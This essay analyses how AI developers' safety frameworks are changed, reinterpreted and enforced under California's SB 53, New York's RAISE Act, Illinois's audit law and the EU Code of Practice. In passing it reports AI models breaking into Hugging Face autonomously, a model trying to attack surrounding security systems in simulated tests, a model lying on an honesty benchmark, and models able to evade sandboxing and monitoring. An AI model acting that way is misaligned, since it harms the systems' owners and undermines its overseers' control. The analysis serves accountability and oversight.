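On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable. It treated the model as High as a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests and the company couldn't rule the capability out.

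The rating matters because a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the associated risk and required safeguards for each level of capability. One entry for High cybersecurity reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", and its only condition is "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

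The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown this ability.

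The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework, but in the column on risks, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to get around sandboxing and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. This gives OpenAI's reading some support, because the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and a safeguard would have little purpose if the risk can't arise without autonomy. In a separate table of capabilities it is still researching, OpenAI also lists a misalignment report as its response to long-range autonomy, which suggests that it already connected the two in 2025. But that entry requires the report for any model rated High and doesn't mention a finding of autonomy.

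The case against OpenAI's reading is simpler. The company put two other conditions in the safeguards column, about external and large-scale internal deployment, so it could have added a third. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, said a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, ten months before anyone had a reason to argue about it. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Two other commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

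The framework already lets OpenAI argue in a safeguards report that a model lacks autonomy. The company can cite "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one reason to think a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, and its Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the evidence is good enough. But under the system card's reading, a belief that the model lacks autonomy removes the need for the report.

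That difference mattered in February because OpenAI would probably have struggled to write a convincing report. It acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete command-line tasks. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only afterwards, which would not be adequate for a safeguards report.

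The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But when Irregular, a security company, gave it attack scenarios that required planning over several stages, it solved none. A spokesperson for OpenAI said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding from the substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

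OpenAI treated its uncertainty about hacking and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It assumed the model could hack at the High level because it couldn't rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no good evidence otherwise. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework.

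The Midas Project seems to have the better reading of the text, though OpenAI's is not absurd. This is reinterpretation, in which a company reads an unchanged commitment as requiring less than its words appear to. OpenAI was at least open about its reading, which it published with the model. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions. It would presumably call such an edit a clarification, but its critics would call it a material modification that removes a safeguard.

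### Which framework does the law bind?

California could have acted on this complaint only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February 2026, and it is unclear from the public record whether it was. Nolan's report that month described the framework's commitments as legally binding. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53. It disputed what the framework meant, but apparently did not dispute that it applied.

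The law required OpenAI to have a published framework by 1 January. The Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate, but OpenAI wrote it before SB 53 existed, and it has no section on critical safety incidents, one of the ten matters a legal framework must cover. It may have been an incomplete legal framework, or OpenAI may have relied on another document. The uncertainty ended on 28 May, when OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the framework for California's law.

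That document is a parallel framework, meaning one that a company adopts to comply with the law while keeping an older and often more detailed voluntary policy. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies "relevant parts" of that approach to specific legal duties. The table compares the two.

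| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary since at least May 2026) | Frontier Governance Framework (binding in California) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main areas of risk | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons including nuclear and radiological ones, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
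| Model that helps novices make known biological weapons | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release | No specific safeguard |
| Model that can attack many well-defended systems unaided | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No specific safeguard |
| Risk remaining after safeguards | No deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | No deployment if it exceeds "acceptable" levels |
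| Outside testing of a model's abilities | OpenAI will arrange it if it considers it warranted and it is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |

The legal framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than the older document, but it is much weaker on what happens when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI copied the older document's descriptions of its most dangerous cyber and biological models almost word for word and left out the instruction to halt development.

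If the Preparedness Framework was the legal framework until a new document replaced it in May, its more precise commitments lost their legal force then, even though OpenAI hadn't deleted any of them. That replacement would surely be a material modification. OpenAI published the new document and explained its purpose, but did not mention that any existing commitment would stop being enforceable. If the Preparedness Framework was never the legal framework, those commitments never had legal force.

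The Attorney General could try to enforce the older Preparedness Framework through OpenAI's legal framework, which says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides to deploy models. This looks like a weak basis for enforcing the whole document. A company can describe a practice without promising to continue it, and OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework may go further than the law requires.

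Anthropic had already separated its Frontier Compliance Framework from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes the framework as "significantly thinner" than the policy and says that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them. On her account, the Attorney General can enforce very little of what made the policy well known. She argues that independent audits wouldn't help much either, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with a document designed to make compliance easy.

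Companies have a reasonable case for keeping two documents. In a voluntary policy, a company can set goals it may miss or tests it may soon replace. Its lawyers would probably remove many of these if failing to follow one could lead to a penalty. Anthropic would be less likely to publish ambitious security goals if each one became a legal duty. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to put its strictest policy in its legal framework.

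When a developer has two safety documents, the public may not realise which promises are legally enforceable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a law that would hold companies to their commitments, and most people had heard only of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer can cite the more demanding document when it talks about safety and the other when somebody accuses it of breaking the law.

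### Rules that a developer doesn't apply

The Midas Project's next complaint concerned OpenAI's new legal framework. On 14 September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It hadn't published a risk tier from its legal framework for any of them, and their system cards didn't mention the tiers.

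OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the legal framework "explains how those safety and security practices align" with regulations. On this view, the assessments under the Preparedness Framework were the required work.

Some of the complaint looks weaker when read against the framework. Forlini describes three tiers in each of four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. In the framework, OpenAI defines tiers for only three categories, because it considers its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and it doesn't tie specific mitigations to any tier. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also promises to publish "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but that promise doesn't clearly cover the tier.

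The missing tier label hardly matters for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, says that the model reached the Critical level under the Preparedness Framework. The definition of Critical is almost identical to that of Tier 3 in the legal framework, so a reader can work out the tier.

Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain, because the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating for it. The framework does rate self-improvement, which is one part of loss of control, and OpenAI has published some relevant tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of simulated tests, and that Astra never did. A model that behaves well in these tests could still be in the highest tier, because the tests measure what a model chooses to do,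 while the tiers mainly concern what it is able to do, such as evading every method of monitoring.

An enforcer would first need to find out whether OpenAI assessed the models for loss of control. The company writes in its legal framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting any remaining risk. If it skipped this work for Astra, it broke its framework. If it did the work and kept the results private, the dispute would be over how much it had to publish as "details". SB 53 separately requires a summary of the results of catastrophic risk assessments, so OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it could publish nothing.

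In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a much clearer rule, which banned it from deploying models that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, the company said the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

xAI might have had a point if MASK measured only honesty in conversation and nobody would use the model for that. But the rule was supposed to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is greater for a coding model, which can act on a computer by itself. If xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have written that a week earlier. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit, so the number may have had some influence on later models.

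Google's dispute was about whether it had released a new model. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends more computation on each question. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

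The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group pressed the point, Google added that further evaluations had also found Deep Think safe enough to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published separate safety documents for it. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

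The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. The extra computation could also explain part of the higher score. But the framework's test is about performance, so Google couldn't avoid it just by showing that the underlying model was old. If Google ran the further evaluations before the launch, it probably met its duty to evaluate, and the remaining complaint is that it didn't tell the public. An enforcer could settle most of this with internal records showing which model was running on 12 February and when Google ran the tests.

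### What discretionary wording leaves to prove

In the xAI dispute, everyone could see the number, and the only question was which models the rule covered. Many commitments are much less precise. The table lists some phrases from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and what the Attorney General would probably have to prove to show a breach of each.

| What OpenAI writes | What an enforcer would have to prove |
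|---|---|
| It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | That using a tier was both appropriate and practicable for this model |
| Its finding on a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment" | That nobody made such a judgment, or that the judgment wasn't genuine |
| It mitigates risks to "acceptable levels" | What level OpenAI had accepted, and that the model exceeded it |
| It "may solicit" input from outside experts | Nothing would be enough, because OpenAI may also choose not to |
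| "We document a justification" for accepting a model's risks | That the document doesn't exist or gives no justification |

The last phrase creates a firm duty, and OpenAI adds that the justification will include foreseeable conditions under which it would stop being valid. An investigator could ask for the written justification for any model the framework covers. If that document said the justification depended on the model being unable to evade monitoring, and a later test showed that the model could evade it, the Attorney General would have a good reason to ask what OpenAI did next.

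"Holistic judgment" is more of a problem because the rest of a framework often depends on it. A company may promise strong safeguards for any model above a threshold, but the promise has no effect until the company decides that a model is above it. If three tests suggest that a model is dangerous and OpenAI concludes that the tests were flawed, an enforcer can't win with the scores alone. It would need a witness, a record showing that staff had reached the opposite conclusion, or perhaps an expert who could persuade a court that OpenAI had not read the evidence honestly.

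Judgment can also make a company more cautious. OpenAI used its judgment to rate GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. A company that followed its test scores mechanically might miss a danger that its tests weren't designed to find. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes its assessments as "holistic", but says that they include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". If the company records those determinations, an enforcer can at least find out what it decided.

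Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework demands and which it merely encourages or allows. Its firmest commitment, an instruction to "halt further development", depends on a finding that OpenAI makes about its own model. The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards it needs, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. This discretion makes the claim in the paper's title easier to defend, despite the instruction to halt.

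One remedy is to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends this for Anthropic's framework, though it calls the framework comparatively detailed. Quantitative thresholds would make breaches easier to prove, but they would also encourage companies to train models to pass particular tests. The thresholds are useful only if those tests measure the danger, and researchers still disagree about which tests do so for biological weapons and loss of control.

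### Did OpenAI's models become "Critical" in July?

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 led to a dispute over the most serious threshold in the Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
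- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI says it will halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. Calvin said that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" would put the models at Critical, because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this wasn't Critical,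 OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

Johnston also acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" might require a more serious flaw than the ones the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI could add that breaking into one company doesn't show an ability to break into many critical systems. Neither objection applies to the second condition, under which one successful attack could be enough. The dispute there would be over whether the attack was new, whether Hugging Face counted as a well-defended target and how general the models' instructions had been.

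OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a thorough review. On 7 August, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the incident. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and called Astra the first model it had designated at that level. So it had apparently never designated the unreleased model from the incident as Critical, and it did not explain in either post why that model fell short.

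This is hard to reconcile with how OpenAI treated Astra. OpenAI began taking stricter precautions with Astra after preliminary tests because it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. The unreleased model had already helped carry out a real attack on another company. OpenAI may have had good technical reasons to rule out a Critical rating for it, but outsiders can't judge those reasons without seeing them.

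The commitment to "halt further development" was also flexible. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the incident, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In August it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. A critic could reasonably say that halting development means stopping all of it. OpenAI could reply that the halt ends once it has specified good enough safeguards, and that the work it continued met them. The text supports this reply, largely because OpenAI decides for itself what the Critical standard is.

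OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI had only said what it expected, so it didn't break a promise. But it was deciding what its most important safety rule required in the same weeks that it had to apply the rule to a nearly finished model.

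By then, the commitment to halt was in the voluntary document. The Attorney General therefore could not have penalised OpenAI under SB 53 just for continuing to develop the July models, even if everyone had agreed that they were Critical.

The incident also revived the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, OpenAI had said misalignment safeguards were necessary only for models with long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated independently for days, so Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now?" OpenAI later said its production safeguards would have prevented the incident, but it had switched them off for the test. In August it introduced monitoring that, unlike the system it described in February, could interrupt Astra's risky actions during training and testing.

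## Do other frontier AI laws control framework changes more tightly?

New York and Illinois copied California's 30-day rule on framework changes almost word for word, and neither state requires a developer to get anyone's approval. The European Union's rule is tighter. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must send its updated framework to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, within five business days, though it doesn't need the office's approval.

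Only the Californian and European rules already apply. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Rule | Who must be told | When | Are reasons needed? | Who may object | Does an outsider check compliance? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
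| California, SB 53 | The public | Within 30 days of a material change | Yes | Nobody beforehand; the Attorney General can sue over a violation | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The public, and a state office if it makes a rule requiring this | Within 30 days of a material change | Yes | Same as California | No | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
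| Illinois, SB 315 | The public | Within 30 days of a material change | Yes | Same as California | Yes, in a yearly audit | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, and in some cases the public through a summary | AI Office: within five business days of internal approval | Yes, for every change | The AI Office, but it has no veto | Only "as appropriate", though the AI Office can investigate | For breaching the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

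### New York adds an office that can make rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not define "material modification" and has no rule on when a change takes effect. A New York court could therefore face the same dispute as a California court over a release inside the 30-day window.

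New York's wording is slightly stricter about content. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten matters, whereas in California and Illinois it must describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording could prevent a developer from weakening a promise by making it vague. If a developer replaced a precise promise of outside testing with a line about consulting third parties where useful, the Attorney General could argue that the new text was not detailed enough to comply. But the developer could still weaken the promise in precise language, for example by limiting outside tests to models above a very high threshold.

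The more important difference is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the Act. The Act specifically allows the office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could probably also define "material modification" or ask for a marked-up copy of each new version. No California agency has these powers. A rule requiring the office's approval for changes would be much easier for a developer to challenge in court, because the examples in the Act concern reporting and publication.

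Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop or deploy a frontier model in New York. The statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, but the office can ask for more. A developer must renew the statement after any material change to the information in it, so if the office asked for a summary of the framework, it would learn of major changes through these renewals. The penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

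Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for subsequent ones to $1 million and $3 million. They can still exceed California's. If a developer broke two promises for each of three models and a court counted six violations, the maximum would be $16 million in New York and $6 million in California. The developer would probably argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already found an earlier one, and the Act doesn't settle this.

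New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amending bill, has also proposed stricter rules. A bill he introduced in May 2026 would set minimum standards for frameworks, which would limit how far a developer could weaken one. Another of his bills would have outsiders verify that developers comply with their own frameworks. Neither appears to have become law.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

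Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires an independent audit of each large developer. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) points out that no other American jurisdiction requires one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the duty to follow the framework, the 30-day rule and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor therefore has to look at how the developer changed its framework as well as whether the developer followed it.

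The developer must give the auditor the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then writes a report that states whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

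This should make it much harder to keep changes secret. An auditor with access to approval records and instructions to staff could find that a company had stopped outside testing in March without publishing a new framework. An auditor would also have to take a position on disputed readings, such as OpenAI's view that its framework didn't require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The auditor could still be too lenient, because the developer chooses and pays it. SB 315 reduces this risk by banning payment that depends on the results and by prohibiting either party from having a financial interest in the other. But it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different firm after a critical report. The Attorney General can see the report "upon request," but the developer can redact it, so the Attorney General may have to ask a court for the redacted passages.

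The audit doesn't test whether the framework is any good. If a developer openly replaces outside testing with internal testing and publishes its reason on time, the auditor should report that it complied. The auditor also can't block a change. Finding a breach doesn't itself impose a penalty, but it gives the Attorney General a published list of deviations to investigate. Failing to have an audit done is a separate violation.

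### The EU Code covers every change

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign it agree to write a framework, follow it and keep it up to date.

A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog, with a version number and date, explaining how and why the framework changed. This applies to "any update", so the signatory must explain an edit even if it calls the edit a clarification. It must then give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of the update being "confirmed", meaning approved under the company's own procedures. This time limit has a clearer starting point than SB 53's.

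Suppose a developer drops outside testing on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes its new framework on 31 March. If it had signed the Code, the AI Office would have the new text by about 8 March, two days before the release. That would leave very little time to investigate, and a developer that approved the change on 9 March could release the model before the Office received the text. The Code requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but it doesn't clearly apply that deadline to later updates.

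The public may learn less under the Code than in California. Signatories publish only a summary of their framework and its updates, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. A company that operates in both places must still meet California's publication rule. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers both sets of rules, so the AI Office should see a change up to about three weeks before the public does.

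Unlike the American laws, the Code also limits what a change can do. The framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art", so a company that dropped a safeguard its leading competitors still used would probably fall short. The limit is weaker if all the leading companies drop the safeguard. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art could decline similarly. This is a realistic concern, because the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or eliminated their promises to stop.

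The Code also requires a signatory's framework to describe, at a high level, the mitigations it would need at each tier of risk. OpenAI's public framework has tiers but doesn't tie specific mitigations to them, which looks like a gap. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller version, or it may argue that its general description of safeguards is enough.

Signatories must assess their frameworks every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework or their compliance with it has been materially undermined. Near misses can be such a ground, even when they involve another company's similar models. The assessment has two parts:

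- **Adequacy:** whether the framework suits the risks from the company's models, including how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months.
- **Adherence:** any instances in which the company didn't follow the framework, the reasons, and what it must do to comply in future.

A company that finds a risk of future breaches must draw up a plan to fix it. Unlike SB 53's yearly review, this assessment should produce a written record of the company's breaches, which the AI Office could request.

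### Why the Code is voluntary and the AI Act isn't

No company has to sign the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, lets companies rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. A company that doesn't follow an approved code or a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It still has to assess and reduce systemic risk, but it doesn't have to keep a changelog or meet the five-day limit if it can satisfy the Commission another way.

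Signing the Code has advantages. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not. A company could leave the Code to escape its rules on changes, but it would have to justify its whole approach from scratch.

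The difference also affects penalties. The Commission fines companies for breaching the AI Act, not the Code, so submitting a changelog a week late doesn't automatically lead to a fine. According to the Code, following it isn't "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A signatory could therefore record and explain every change correctly and still break the law if its safeguards became inadequate.

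### What the AI Office can do about a weak framework

The AI Office can't strike out a clause in a framework or restore an earlier version, so it has to use its general enforcement powers over information, models and risk-reduction measures.

If a signatory dropped outside testing, the AI Office would probably first ask why in a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange with the company's staff. It could then formally demand documents, such as test results. If these weren't enough, it could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. According to Christoph, a company that refuses to cooperate faces a fine.

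The power to demand changes is narrower than many summaries suggest. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, but the duty to manage systemic risk is in Article 55. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists the remaining powers, which are to request mitigations if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, and to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A weak paragraph in a framework probably wouldn't be enough for either, because the AI Office would have to show that the model itself was a problem.

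The Commission can also accept commitments from a developer during a structured dialogue and make them legally binding. If a developer committed to outside testing this way, it presumably couldn't remove the commitment by updating its framework. This is the strongest control on later changes in any of the four regimes, but it depends on the developer offering the commitment, most likely to avoid something worse.

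These powers became available on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves took effect. The AI Office described dialogues as its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and said it would use formal powers where dialogues weren't sufficient. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer over its framework.

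The possible fines are far larger than in the United States. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. But the AI Office has a small staff for the job. Tech Policy Press reported in July 2026 that the office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

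Even a well-staffed office would have trouble judging some changes. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the EU AI Office relies on definitions that companies partly set themselves when it enforces rules. For example, a developer decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This could help expose reinterpretation, such as when a company changes what it accepts as proof of safety without editing its framework.

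### What American proposals would change

Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The blocking powers described in the article apply to models, so a regulator could stop a release without the power to reject the framework behind it.

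Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would come closest to regulating amendments directly. Under the version her office summarised in July, a federal official would set the criteria for material changes, which developers now set themselves. But the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have little basis for rejecting a framework, or a change to one, for being too weak.

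Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. If a company had dropped outside testing, the regulator could presumably refuse to approve its next model until somebody tested it. That would give the regulator a good deal of indirect control over frameworks, but less over changes that affected only internal use, such as looser rules on which staff can access model weights.

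The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice that staff had stopped following a safeguard long before a yearly auditor would. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers could make a weaker framework less useful to a developer, but they wouldn't let the government reject one. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

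A more modest federal draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in June 2026. LawAI describes the draft's transparency duties as similar to those in California and New York, which suggests that a regulator couldn't reject a company's framework. The draft would also add a system of private auditors under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their audits, like those in Illinois, could reveal that a company had broken its framework, but probably wouldn't stop it from adopting a weaker one.

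Anthropic's own bill, which the company circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it in October, would give the government less power. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Weakening a framework would rarely meet that test by itself. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten. If the final version overrode the states' framework rules without requiring developers to explain changes, they could lose even that duty.

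OpenAI's position has been mixed. In June it proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). That would presumably keep the 30-day rule and let developers continue to amend their frameworks without approval, but it would prevent states from adding stricter rules later. In August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. A tougher law wouldn't necessarily restrict amendments, since it might only require faster incident reports or raise penalties. For a regulator to reject a change, California would have to give an agency that power and set a standard for using it.

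## What is enforced self-regulation, and what does the regulator ratify?

The criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that each company write its own rules and that a regulator ratify them or send them back. Breaking the ratified rules would be an offence. Ratification means official approval, without which a company's rule has no legal effect. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, expanded the proposal and presented it as one of several options, which would not suit every industry.

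Braithwaite thought governments would never have enough inspectors. At an American drug company's Australian subsidiary, the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with notice. The company's own head office sent three inspectors twice a year, for more than a week each time, without warning. But a company that can police itself may not want to, and Braithwaite expected companies to ignore most recommendations that would cost them money in the long run.

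He also thought that rules written for every company at once tended to be either very long or too vague to enforce. For example, many countries required company accounts to be "true and fair", and an accused company could easily find an accountant to say that its accounts met that standard. A company's own accounting rules could be short and exact because they had to fit only that company.

### How a company's rules get legal force

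The legislature would first set minimum standards, and the regulator could not ratify rules that fell below them. Braithwaite used coal mining to show that such standards could be demanding without being detailed. Legislators could tell the regulator to reject any rules that would not make a mine safer than the existing statute did, or to make its approvals strict enough to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. They could also tell it not to accept the industry's "state of the art", because American miners were far more likely to die at work than British ones. The EU's code of practice for AI, by contrast, uses the state of the art as its minimum.

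Each company would then draft rules for its own circumstances, and citizens' groups could comment before the regulator decided whether to approve them. Ayres and Braithwaite added that the regulator could write default rules, which would apply to any company that had not won approval for its own. If the defaults were strict, companies would have a reason to propose convincing alternatives.

The regulator would ratify a developer's rules rather than its individual decisions. If it approved a rule that an outside laboratory must test every new model for weapons risk, it would not need to approve each model. The developer's internal compliance group would handle most day-to-day enforcement. Government inspectors would mainly check that the group was independent and tough, partly by looking at how many violators the developer had disciplined.

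If managers overruled the compliance group, its director would have to tell the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. The group's routine reports would stay confidential as long as management acted on them. Drug companies had persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration that internal inspectors would write less frankly if officials read all their reports, and Braithwaite thought the argument had merit.

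The government could punish a company for breaking its own ratified rules even if the company still met the general standard behind them. An American court had already accepted a similar principle when it upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from the specifications on which the government had approved its cars. Chrysler had argued that the cars still met federal emission limits.

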